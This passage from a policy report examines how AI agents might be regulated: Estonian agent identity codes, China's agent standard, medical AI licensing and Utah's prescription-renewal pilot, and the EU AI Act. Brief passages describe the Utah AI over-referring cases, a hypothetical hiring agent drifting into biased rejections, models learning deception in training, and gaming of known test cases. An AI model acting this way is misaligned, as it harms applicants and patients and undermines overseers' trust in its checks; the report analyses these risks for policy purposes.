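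RIA also wants people to be able to withdraw an agent's permissions so that it can no longer act on them. This works well for payments and tax returns. It is less useful for the blood tests, because an agent that has already read them may have stored a summary in its memory or sent the data to its provider. Withdrawing permission would stop the agent from reading next year's results, but the health fund couldn't erase the earlier ones from the agent's memory or the provider's systems.

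### Why the code is not legal personhood

The June announcement caused some confusion. Ilves cites a Bloomberg headline, "Estonia to grant AI bots legal rights with personal ID numbers", and a former minister who wrote that Estonia was preparing to create the first official non-human member of society.

The ministry says an agent would not be a separate person or gain rights of its own. Everything it did would be tied to the person who put it to use. Unlike the A-corp that Arbel and colleagues propose, it could not own property, make contracts or be sued in its own name. If a bakery's agent ordered flour from a mill, the contract would be the bakery owner's, and the mill could not sue the agent, which would have no assets of its own to claim.

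Amending the Public Information Act is consistent with this position, because a government that wanted to create a new kind of legal person would more naturally start with its civil code, where it could set out what that person may own and who pays its debts.

Unlike an agent, an accountant who steals from a client or ignores instructions can be sued, prosecuted or struck off. When an agent does the same, its owner bears the loss unless someone else, such as the provider, is liable under ordinary law. The owner might have chosen a reputable product and set a sensible limit, but still lost money because the provider left a security hole open. The code would help the mill find the owner, but it would do little to help the owner recover anything from the provider.

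Ilves describes the code as a second identity for the owner, not an identifier for a particular agent. Any of the owner's software can use it, however often the owner replaces that software. Ilves cites Taavi Kotka, an earlier chief information officer, who argues that a person might run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on the same day and needs just one separate identity to entrust to all of them.

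This neatly avoids the problem of counting agents, because the state only has to count people. If the bakery's agent starts five subagents for five suppliers, they can all act under the owner's one code, and nobody has to decide whether they are one agent or six. The October version, with one agent for each person, might work the same way if the ministry lets several programs share a registration. If it allows only one program, people who use one agent for tax and another for health records will have to leave one unregistered.

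If one of the bakery's six agents sends a false order, the code they share leads to the owner but doesn't show which agent sent it. Withdrawing the code's mandates would stop all six. To identify the faulty agent and keep the others working, the owner would need her provider's logs or a separate credential for each agent.

### Cybernetica's objections

The most detailed criticism that Daily Baltic reports came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. In 11 pages of comments, the company called the draft incomplete, contradictory and poorly prepared, said it could be dangerous if adopted as written, and advised ministries not to approve it.

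Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, argued that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a strong way to prove its identity and to sign, comparable to the ID card or the phone-based Mobile-ID and Smart-ID. Ansper warned that the security of the whole system could fall if agents had weaker credentials and their owners gave them broad authority.

One objection to agent codes is that an intruder could misuse the credentials behind them. A personal code is safe to print on an invoice only because it is useless without a credential, and the same would have to be true of an agent code. A person unlocks a credential with a PIN, but an agent that pays bills overnight needs one it can use while its owner is asleep. Someone who broke into the agent's computer might be able to use it too. Estonians log in with their digital identities nearly 500 million times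 a year and make more than 100 million legally binding signatures, so a security weakness could do a lot of harm.

Narrow mandates would limit the damage from a stolen credential, since one that can only read VAT records is much less dangerous than one that can also sign contracts. But Ansper was concerned about users who grant broad authority, and many people will probably do so to save time, just as they accept every permission a phone app requests.

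The plan might also fail because registration is voluntary. As with the AI AGENT Act, an agent that works through its owner's browser would look like the owner. The code can show that a registered agent made a payment, but a payment without a code could still come from an agent.

Vahtras defended the plan by pointing out that people already use agents to read email, check bank balances and buy flights, and that some give them their credit card details. Doing nothing would leave these risks in place, and a limited mandate is safer than a shared card number. Vahtras also said that the codes would help people distinguish themselves from the machines acting in their name, without giving agents their own identities.

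The second reply addresses the fear of legal personhood but not Ansper's point about how an agent proves that it is entitled to use a code. Starting with individuals who have one agent each is a better response, because it limits how much can go wrong while the government learns, but it doesn't supply the missing credential. RIA's project runs until April 2028 with a budget of €1 million, and its detailed architecture will depend on analysis and testing. The government could reasonably pass a law first and leave the technical details to regulations, but it would be unwise to let agents make payments or sign anything before it has decided how they will authenticate themselves.

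### China's standard for connecting agents

China's State Administration for Market Regulation released a standard called "Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection" on 26 June 2026. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes it, based on a report by the state broadcaster CCTV. Its seven parts range from the overall architecture to the creation of identity codes and how agents use tools. The standard is meant to bring all AI agents under a unified system of identity management.

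The standard is mainly meant to help agents work together safely across different organisations' systems. For example, a manufacturer's purchasing agent might need to recognise a supplier's sales agent before exchanging prices with it. CCTV also presented the standard as a way for businesses to save money, since they could use standardised components instead of building their own and bring products to market sooner.

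China's system is closer to Google's A2A protocol than to Estonia's mandates. A national system could be more trustworthy than A2A, where operators describe their own agents, but that depends on who issues the codes and what the issuer checks first. A counterparty can rely on a code to find someone responsible if a public body issues it after verifying the company, but a code that a company generates for its own agent is little more than a consistent label.

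The release of China's national standard for agent identity codes doesn't establish that registration is compulsory there. Under Chinese law, companies must follow mandatory national standards but can ignore recommended ones unless a regulation or contract requires them. CCTV's description of a single framework for all agents sounds like a mandatory standard, while its emphasis on lower costs fits a recommended one. A recommended standard can still be hard to avoid if large platforms or government buyers insist on it. Even a mandatory standard for how identity codes work wouldn't necessarily require anyone to register an agent before using it.

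### Identifying the owner or the agent

Under Ilves's design, the bakery's owner in Tartu could replace her agent with a rival company's product and keep the same Estonian code, because the owner would be the same. A code that identifies the agent itself would normally have to change, so suppliers could tell the new agent from the old one and avoid blaming it for its predecessor's mistakes. But whoever issues such codes has to decide what counts as one agent, which Ilves's design avoids.

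The two kinds of code could be used together. A bank that received both would know which software sent a payment order and which customer authorised it. Estonia might eventually want something similar. Its government hopes to raise the issue of recognising agents' digital identities at EU level once it has tested the system, and foreign services may want to know more about an agent than its owner's name.

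The Estonian code currently links a person to the software acting for them, and the mandates record what that software is allowed to do. Neither records the agent's model, memory or tools, so a supplier who looked up the code would not learn that the agent had gained a new skill.

China's standard covers how agents deploy tools, but a common method for deploying tools doesn't list the tools a particular agent has. Nor does an identity code by itself reveal an agent's model or the contents of its memory. The code could serve as the key to a record of an agent's tools, model and memory, if somebody kept one and updated it. Estonia could add such a record too. The question is still open there, because RIA's project includes working out what services need to know about agents and the people responsible for them.

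## Licences for AI systems that practise medicine

An Estonian agent code would show a bank whose agent it was dealing with, but not whether the agent was competent. Registers like Hadfield's wouldn't test competence either, but licensing would. American doctors need a licence to prescribe drugs, and several proposals would extend similar licensing to AI systems. Utah has instead waived its rules so that one company's AI can renew prescriptions without a licence.

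### Exams and a residency for software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI as a device. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Language models fit this system badly because the same model can interpret lab results, suggest an antibiotic dose and answer a patient's questions. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, adds in its summary of the article that one company may build the model, another fine-tune it and others add plug-ins, with nobody clearly accountable for the whole.

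Bressman and colleagues propose a licence modelled on a doctor's career. An AI system would first take "national board examinations", technical tests for each thing its developer wants it to do. It would then complete a "residency", a supervised pilot in health systems accredited for the purpose. The licence would define the system's scope of practice, meaning which functions it may perform, for which patients and with how much autonomy. For example, a system might be licensed to read adults' chest X-rays under supervision, but not children's.

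Each hospital would then decide which of the licensed functions to allow on its wards, as hospitals already do with surgeons. It would monitor the results and could switch the system off. Every year the developer would run updated tests on the system, and a licensing board would review its clinical record. The board would also handle complaints, and could put a system on probation, order a patch, or suspend or revoke the licence. It would keep a public database of disciplined models.

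The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for a system's mistakes if it had a restricted licence or did high-risk work. Liability would move to the developer as the system gained autonomy. Ideally a new federal board would run the licensing system, but the FDA could do the initial assessment and state medical boards could handle discipline. Assessment by the FDA would spare developers from applying to 50 states.

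CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?*, from Harvard Law School's health policy centre, would attach the licence to the base model. Alone, this would have the same weakness as SB 53, because a licensed model can do more once somebody gives it new tools. The hospital's permission partly makes up for this because it covers the system as installed there. A hospital that added a dosing tool could test the combination before using it with patients. How well this worked would depend on the hospital, and a small rural one may have nobody able to run such a test.

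Penn LDI reports that Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter have endorsed the approach. They think licensing matters most for clinical AI that sets its own goals, plans the steps and carries them out unsupervised, which describes an agent.

### The Healthy Technology Act

Representative David Schweikert, a Republican, introduced the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 7 January 2025. The bill would let AI systems prescribe drugs without creating any of these institutions. An AI technology could count as a "practitioner" under federal drug law if the state concerned authorised it to prescribe and the FDA approved, cleared or authorised it. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025) lists the FDA procedures that would qualify, which are mostly the ordinary ones for medical devices.

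The permission would therefore attach to a product that the FDA has reviewed. The bill has no exam, supervised period or disciplinary system of its own. It also has no rule on updates, so the FDA's rules on modified devices would presumably determine when a new version needed another review. A state could add stricter conditions.

The bill is still in committee and, like Warner's AI AGENT Act, will lapse unless the current Congress passes it. Even if it had passed, no chatbot could have qualified under it as of July 2026, when an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press).

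### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions in Utah. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) has published its contract with Doctronic, which is still titled a draft although the parties signed it in October 2025. The initial term was 12 months, and the contract could be extended once by up to 12 more.

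Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She proves her identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle. The software matches the label to her name and looks up her latest prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or recent lab tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days and the prescription goes to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers her to a doctor. She or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. The software can't measure her blood pressure, but an article in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can.

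The system may renew prescriptions only for drugs on an approved list of about 190. It can't renew controlled substances, start a new prescription or change a treatment, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The contract reduces human review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor checks each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor checks each decision afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company has since described a second phase in which it would check only a 10% sample, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That change would need the office's written approval under the contract.

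Legally, the AI has no licence. The state's licensing division has promised not to enforce its rules against Doctronic for this one task, and not to discipline the company's doctors merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal. Injured patients can still sue, but the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI.

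### What the first results measure

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they didn't, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it sounds. A second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it, because nobody reviewed the approved cases again. The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed something it failed to ask about. The state has since started an independent review. In the remaining 3% of cases, neither doctor was satisfied with the renewal as it stood. A doctor could stop these renewals during the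 first phase, but in the third phase most would go straight to the pharmacy.

The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious. Referring too many cases is safer than referring too few, but it reduces the time saved.

About three months into the pilot, the office said on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. In Yesil (2026), *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, a physician points out that agreement with reviewers shows that the system follows the protocol, not that patients avoid harm from their drugs over time.

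Bressman's main complaint, which he made to the Associated Press, is that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. The company's published evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 telehealth consultations, in which the AI's diagnosis matched the clinician's about 80% of the time. The study tested diagnosis, but the state was giving the AI permission to handle renewals. Bressman's own proposal would have required the system to pass an exam on renewals first.

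The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend it, arguing that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The board's chair, Alan Smith, was particularly worried about blood thinners, which are on the list and can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Pilot* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a doctor was still approving every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks.

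This is a good defence of the first phase, but the board's objection applies mainly to the third. The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and set up a joint working group with the board. In August the pilot was still in its first phase.

Doctronic holds the waiver, which covers "its artificial intelligence technology" without naming a model or version. The company needs written approval to change its plan, but no clause requires a new review when it changes the software. In the plan, it promises continuous improvement, and one of its founders has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did so after 200 patients, the count wouldn't restart, so doctors might check only 50 patients' renewals under the more permissive version before the second phase began. The office could insist on starting again, but only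 if it knew about the change and realised that it mattered.

### Licensing the company

Other states may turn waivers like Utah's into permanent licences. The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model law for them. Perrone reports that many state bills, including ones in Iowa and Idaho, follow its template. A bill to license autonomous medical AI advanced in the Iowa House in March over a physicians' group's objections, according to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026).

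The latest version, the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), would license a company to operate its AI at a set level of autonomy. The company would normally start with a two-year provisional licence, during which the state could limit its patients, its tasks or the areas it serves. To get a full licence, it would have to show that its AI performed at least as well as humans. The state could fine a company or suspend or revoke its licence.

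Much of the testing would therefore take place on patients. The state would have to decide on an application within 90 days, or 120 if the application needed a full ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a temporary licence if it swore that it met the minimum requirements. Cicero wants to stop officials from blocking applications by ignoring them, but under this rule an understaffed office could end up licensing a system that nobody had checked.

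Because software changes, the model law would require a company to keep a copy of every version it used, including weights, decision logic and prompts, for two years so that auditors could replay a patient's case. The requirement doesn't apply to parts the company can't access, such as a language model it rents from a large developer. If the developer had replaced that model since the patient's visit, the auditors couldn't fully replay the case. SB 53 has the opposite gap, since it covers the model but overlooks much of what companies build around it.

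| Scheme | What gets permission | Evidence of competence | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | The base model, with further permission from each hospital | Exams and a supervised pilot | Annual retest |
| Healthy Technology Act | A product reviewed by the FDA | Whatever the FDA and the state require | No rule in the bill |
| Utah pilot | A company, for one task | A vetted safety plan, then review by doctors | Written approval for changes to the plan only |
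| Cicero Institute | A company, at a set level of autonomy | Results from a provisional period | A stored copy of each version, except rented models |

### One doctor and many copies

Medical licensing depends on the holder remaining the same person. A doctor forgets some things and learns others in the ten years after her exams, but these changes are gradual. An AI system can become almost a different practitioner overnight if its developer replaces the model and keeps the name. An annual retest might not catch the change for months.

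One reply is that software is much easier to examine than a doctor. A board could put an AI system through thousands of test cases overnight, so it could require the exams after every significant update instead of once a year. This would improve the proposal by Bressman and colleagues. The residency couldn't be repeated as often because it takes time and real patients, so the board would still have to decide which updates were serious enough to require a new one. The board would also need to keep the test cases secret, or developers could train their systems to pass them.

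Because an AI system runs as many copies of the same software, a faulty update could affect all its patients on the same day, whereas a careless doctor can harm only her own. A correction can spread just as fast, while a medical board can't correct a common misconception in every doctor at once. Revoking the system's licence would also withdraw all the copies at the same time, which could leave thousands of people without their usual source of prescriptions. Cicero's model law would require companies to plan for this.

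Copies of a licensed model can also diverge. Two hospitals might give the same model different tools, instructions and records to learn from, until its exam results no longer described either system very well. The local permissions that Bressman and colleagues propose are the best answer to this divergence, provided that hospitals repeat their checks when they change their systems.

Discipline is harder to apply to software. A national database of disciplined doctors is useful because a doctor who moves to another state is still the same person, but a developer whose model appeared in the public database could fine-tune the model and apply again under a new name. The database should therefore list the company as well as the model, and a board should ask every applicant which earlier models its system derives from.

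*Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial published with the proposal, calls the idea a clever thought experiment but questions who would be responsible for a licensed system and whether regulators would have the expertise to judge it. Licensing the company, as Cicero suggests, would make clear who is responsible, although the company may not control the model it rents. Utah's experience suggests that regulators' expertise is a real difficulty. The five AI specialists who oversee the pilot include no doctors, and the medical board, which has the clinical knowledge, had no say before the launch. Cicero's nine-member advisory board would include four health professionals and four members with expertise in fields such as AI and patient safety. Any general rule that materially restricted what licensed systems may do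 would need a two-thirds vote, so the health professionals could not pass one without at least two of the other members.

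## Agents as systems under the EU AI Act

Unlike the medical licensing proposals, which cover one profession, the European Union's AI Act covers nearly every sector. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and sets most of its duties according to what a product is for. It has no separate category for agents, but it regulates the assembled product as well as the model inside it. Unlike California's SB 53, it can therefore apply to a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model.

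### Models and systems

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls the AI system the Act's main regulatory unit. *Article 3* of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to operate with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system works out from its inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models late in the process, because these models have no particular purpose by which to judge their risk.

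Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, explain the difference with a formula from a standard textbook:

y = f(x; θ)

The formula, in which x is the input, y is the output and θ is the weights, describes a model. The interface, tools, memory and connections to other software belong to the system, which is where the weight-scope gap arises.

The line between model and system determines who has which duties. If connecting a model to a company's files legally counted as changing the model, thousands of ordinary businesses could become model providers. Hacker and Holweg therefore treat document retrieval as part of the system. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, tools and orchestration also appear to be part of the system. As a rule, a company becomes the provider of a new model only if it changes the weights using at least about a third of the original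 training computation.

Model providers must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. They must also assess and reduce risks if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act classes systems as prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk or minimal-risk. The EU's AI Office supervises models, and national authorities supervise most systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, also puts the AI Office in charge of supervising most systems built by the same company as their model. The AI Office would therefore supervise a hiring agent from OpenAI, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's hiring agent built on a rented OpenAI model.

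Hacker and Holweg classify agents as systems. The Commission largely agrees in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, though it calls its views preliminary. It says an agent is a system that typically contains a general-purpose model, so the rules for models and the rules for systems are both relevant. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also count towards classifying it as a systemic-risk model. This makes model developers consider agents in general, but not examine what one customer's agent has learned.

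### Oversight at the orchestration layer

The orchestration layer is the software that directs models, tools and other agents. It might split a request into parts, assign each part to a subagent, pass notes between the subagents, check their work and determine when a person's approval is needed.

Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards this layer. Its design determines which tools a model can use, what information it retains and how much it can do without permission. One orchestrating agent can also spread a mistake to all its subagents. Testing each component separately would miss such problems, so they argue for testing agents in the setting where they will work.

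One option is a new legal category of "GPAI (general-purpose AI) agents" for agents that many companies use as building blocks. Examples include an agent that evaluates people for employers, universities and hospitals, and one that installs security updates on laptops around the world. Regulating such an agent at its source would spare each customer a separate assessment. It would also cover agents built on models too small for the Act's rules on models, and uses, such as security updates, that are not on any high-risk list.

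Hacker and Holweg conclude that the new category isn't urgent. They argue that the main risk usually comes from the model, which the Act already regulates, and that an agent typically uses the model's capabilities without creating fundamentally new ones. They add that more rules would burden small firms, and that EU laws on cybersecurity and product liability already cover some of the harm. The argument about capabilities is the least convincing, given how much stored skills added to agents' capabilities in *SkillsBench*. A model's developer can't test for skills that customers haven't written yet. Hacker and Holweg accept that persistent memory and direct access to tools could strengthen the case for a new category.

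Their proposals are more modest than a shift to the orchestration layer suggests. For high-risk uses, they would specify how often and how thoroughly people must review an autonomous agent's work, and require records of each review. Two further changes to the Act concern businesses that use general-purpose agents for high-risk purposes.

They also propose three changes to contract law. An agent could bind its principal without anyone reviewing the deal, but the law would list transactions that agents can't make alone, such as selling a company's core assets. A "traffic light" would show the limits of an agent's authority in a form that both people and software can read. Their example is Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held liable after its chatbot gave a customer misleading information about bereavement fares. A traffic light could have shown that the chatbot had authority to sell tickets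 but not to grant discounts. This would have protected the airline, but a grieving customer might easily have missed the signal.

### A hiring agent that changes

Suppose that in January 2028 a software company in Lyon starts selling a hiring agent that runs on an American developer's model. The agent ranks job applications, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. A hotel chain in Porto buys the agent.

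Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the Lyon company is the provider of a high-risk system. It must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, and carry out a conformity assessment before selling the agent. For hiring systems, the provider does this assessment itself, without an outside examiner. The hotel chain, which the Act calls a deployer, must follow the instructions, monitor the agent and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system in decisions about them. The American developer has the duties of a model provider.

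By September the agent has changed in two ways. It has kept notes on which applicants the recruiters choose, and has inferred that they rarely interview people with gaps in their employment. It now ranks these applicants lower, which disadvantages parents returning to work. The hotel chain has also connected the agent to its email, so it can reject the bottom half of applicants before a recruiter sees them.

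Under the Act, a change to a system after release is a substantial modification if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. According to Recital 128, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment.

The email tool probably qualifies, because the Lyon company assessed an agent that advised recruiters, and now many of the rejections get no human review. Because the hotel chain made the change, it becomes the provider of the modified agent and has to assess it. The Lyon company must help by supplying documents, technical access and information about known faults. If the Lyon company had sent the same tool to all its customers in an update, it would have had to do the new assessment itself. A tool that only added interviews to a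 calendar probably wouldn't require a new assessment.

It is harder to tell whether the notes are a substantial modification. The Act exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them at the start. The Lyon company could rely on this if it had used its technical documents to explain how the agent would adapt to each employer, set limits on that adaptation and address the risk of bias. If the documents did not mention memory, the notes might well be a substantial modification, although it is unclear who would have made it.

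The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A provider therefore has a reason to write a broad one, such as "the agent learns from recruiters' decisions", which could cover almost any change. Recital 128 limits the exception somewhat by describing learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That wording fits a new way of ranking applicants better than a new power to reject them.

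Even when the exception applies, the provider of a system that learns must design it to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. The hotel chain's agent has this problem. It ranks people with employment gaps lower, so recruiters see and interview fewer of them, and the agent treats the smaller number of interviews as further evidence that recruiters don't want them.

A provider could detect the drift by giving the agent the same invented applications every month and comparing the rankings. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, discusses a similar approach that would compare a general-purpose model's capabilities or individual answers before and after a modification to decide whether the modified model counts as a new one.

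### Monitoring and the public database

Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. If the Lyon company has 400 customers, it may have 400 agents with different notes, and many employers will be reluctant to share applicants' details. Logs may not help much either, because the hotel chain could delete February's logs before September, and then nobody could trace how the agent learned to mark people down. If the company discovers discrimination, it may have to report a serious incident, because the Act's definition includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

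The Act also has a public database. Article 49, reproduced online in Springlex's *Article 49 Registration*, requires a provider to register itself and its system before selling a system for most of the listed high-risk uses. Providers must also register a system for a listed use if they have concluded that it poses too little risk to count as high-risk. Public authorities generally have to register their use of high-risk systems, but private employers don't. Some entries, including those on policing and migration, are in a restricted section.

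An entry describes the product's purpose, the information it uses and, briefly, how it works. The provider must keep the entry up to date. An applicant in Porto could learn from the entry that the Lyon company sells a hiring agent, but not that the hotel chain uses it or what its notes contain. But if the hotel chain became a provider by adding the email tool, it would have to register the modified agent under its own name.

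### Which dates moved

The 2026 amendments postponed many of these rules, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people they are interacting with AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | No |
| High-risk classification and the main duties of providers and deployers (Articles 6–27) | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices | Yes, from August 2026 and August 2027 |
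| New assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43) | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Public database (Article 49) | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | 2 August 2026 | No, but the Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 |

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the registration duty as in force since August. But the article that determines which systems are high-risk doesn't yet apply to hiring agents, so their providers probably have nothing to register, and no new assessments or monitoring to carry out, until December 2027. The amendments also shortened the database entries for systems that providers consider exempt, although Steptoe, a law firm, notes that registration and monitoring remain mandatory.

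The high-risk rules apply to older systems only after a significant change to their design. If the Lyon company had launched its agent in November 2027, it could keep selling copies of the same type without complying until it made such a change. A new tool from the company might count as a design change, but a customer's notes probably wouldn't, because the designers intended the agent to remember things. An agent could therefore change a great deal through memory and remain exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

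### General-purpose agents and the high-risk list

The hotel chain could screen applications with a general office agent instead of specialised hiring software. Hacker and Holweg conclude that this agent would not be high-risk when sold, because its provider didn't intend it specifically for hiring. Being able to screen applicants isn't enough, and a cautious provider can exclude high-risk uses in its instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues more broadly that the Act faces significant obstacles because it predates the widespread use of agents.

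One reply is that the rules still cover the agent through Article 25. Under that article, a business that changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose to a high-risk one becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the hotel chain used the office agent to screen applicants, it would take on the duties that the Lyon company has for its specialised agent.

This closes the legal loophole but gives the work to a business poorly placed to do it. The hotel chain would need information about the model's training data, which only the developer has. The office agent's provider would normally have to cooperate, but the Act excuses a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Hacker and Holweg propose extending the duty to cooperate to model developers. The July amendments partly do this by requiring companies that supply a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information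 and access they will provide. It is unclear how much this would help a hotel chain whose supplier had prohibited the use.

The rules for regulated products may also miss some uses of agents. Whether software counts as a medical device usually depends on what its manufacturer intended it for, so a doctor who used a general-purpose agent for diagnosis might not trigger the rules. Hacker and Holweg think Article 25 should override this principle, and they propose an amendment or guidelines to confirm that it does.

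The purpose might also change without anyone consciously changing it. A hotel manager might ask the office agent to "sort out staffing for the summer", and the agent might start screening applicants. A court could find that the hotel chain had changed the purpose by giving such a broad instruction, but Article 25 doesn't clearly cover an agent that takes on high-risk work without being specifically told to.

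The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address another way of avoiding the list, which is to divide a high-risk task among several agents. The guidelines would treat linked agents as one system if the agents together serve a high-risk purpose. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines aren't binding but that national authorities are expected to follow them.

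Article 25 doesn't help when the use isn't on the list. Paying a bakery's suppliers isn't a listed use, so that agent could gain any number of tools and skills without needing an assessment or a database entry. The Act's prohibitions would still apply to it, and some, such as the ban on harmful subliminal manipulation, don't depend on what the provider intended.

### Classifying agents by autonomy

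*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, suggests sorting agents by how independently they act. It argues that lists of uses work poorly for agents that can do many things, and that measures of a model's capability overlook how much control the user has. Its five levels depend on the range of an agent's tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and what tools and environments it can reach.

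The brief is mainly about liability. Users would remain largely responsible for agents at levels 1 and 2, which do narrow tasks under close supervision. Responsibility would begin to move to developers at levels 3 and 4, and developers would bear more of it at level 5, where people have little control. The brief counts both the company that trained the model and the one that built the software around it as developers. The idea comes from British law on self-driving cars, which moves responsibility for the driving from the person in the car to the company behind the technology.

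This classification would reflect a change that a list of uses can miss. The email tool made the Lyon company's agent more autonomous without changing its model or line of work. Applied mechanically, though, the scheme would reward the hotel chain for giving up control by reducing its liability. Interface recognises this danger and says users should remain responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it. The British rules were also untested when Interface published the brief, because no self-driving cars were yet operating on the roads under them.

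Interface acknowledges that measuring autonomy is still an open research problem, so the levels would be difficult to write into the Act. But some increases in autonomy are easy to identify, such as letting an agent reject job applicants without a recruiter's approval. The Commission could state in its guidelines that such a change to a high-risk system is normally a substantial modification. This would not require assigning the agent a level.

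## The case for regulating companies and users instead

Under the EU's rules, somebody has to decide when an agent has changed enough to count as a new system. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would avoid most such decisions by regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Other scholars would rely on ordinary liability law, or on the checks that banks and online shops already make. None of them thinks the law needs to treat the agent as separate from the people who build and use it.

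### Problems with regulating models or uses

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 53. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that such thresholds made sense because larger training runs need more chips and energy, which regulators can track, and because the size of a run roughly predicts what the model can do.

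This link weakened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. o1 did better with more time to think, so its abilities depended partly on the computation used to run it. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, although SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Thinking time adds to the weight-scope gap, much as memory and tools do.

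Training computation is also getting harder to count. If a developer uses one model to write practice problems for another, it is unclear whether the computation spent on the problems should count. If models keep learning after release, a law might have to count all the computation used to run them, and the threshold would then be a poor indicator of how capable they are. A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities.

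Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to regulating uses. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and various services. It covered small steps towards a decision as well as the decision itself, so a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, which influences who sees the advertisement. Rules on uses can also come too late, because a business such as a bakery has little chance of noticing if the model it uses learned to deceive people during training.

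### Duties that follow the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is illustrative. A high threshold would spare start-ups and let regulators concentrate on the five to ten American firms that the paper puts at the frontier. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one.

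SB 53 partly takes this approach, because its strictest duties depend on a developer's revenue as well as on the computation used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

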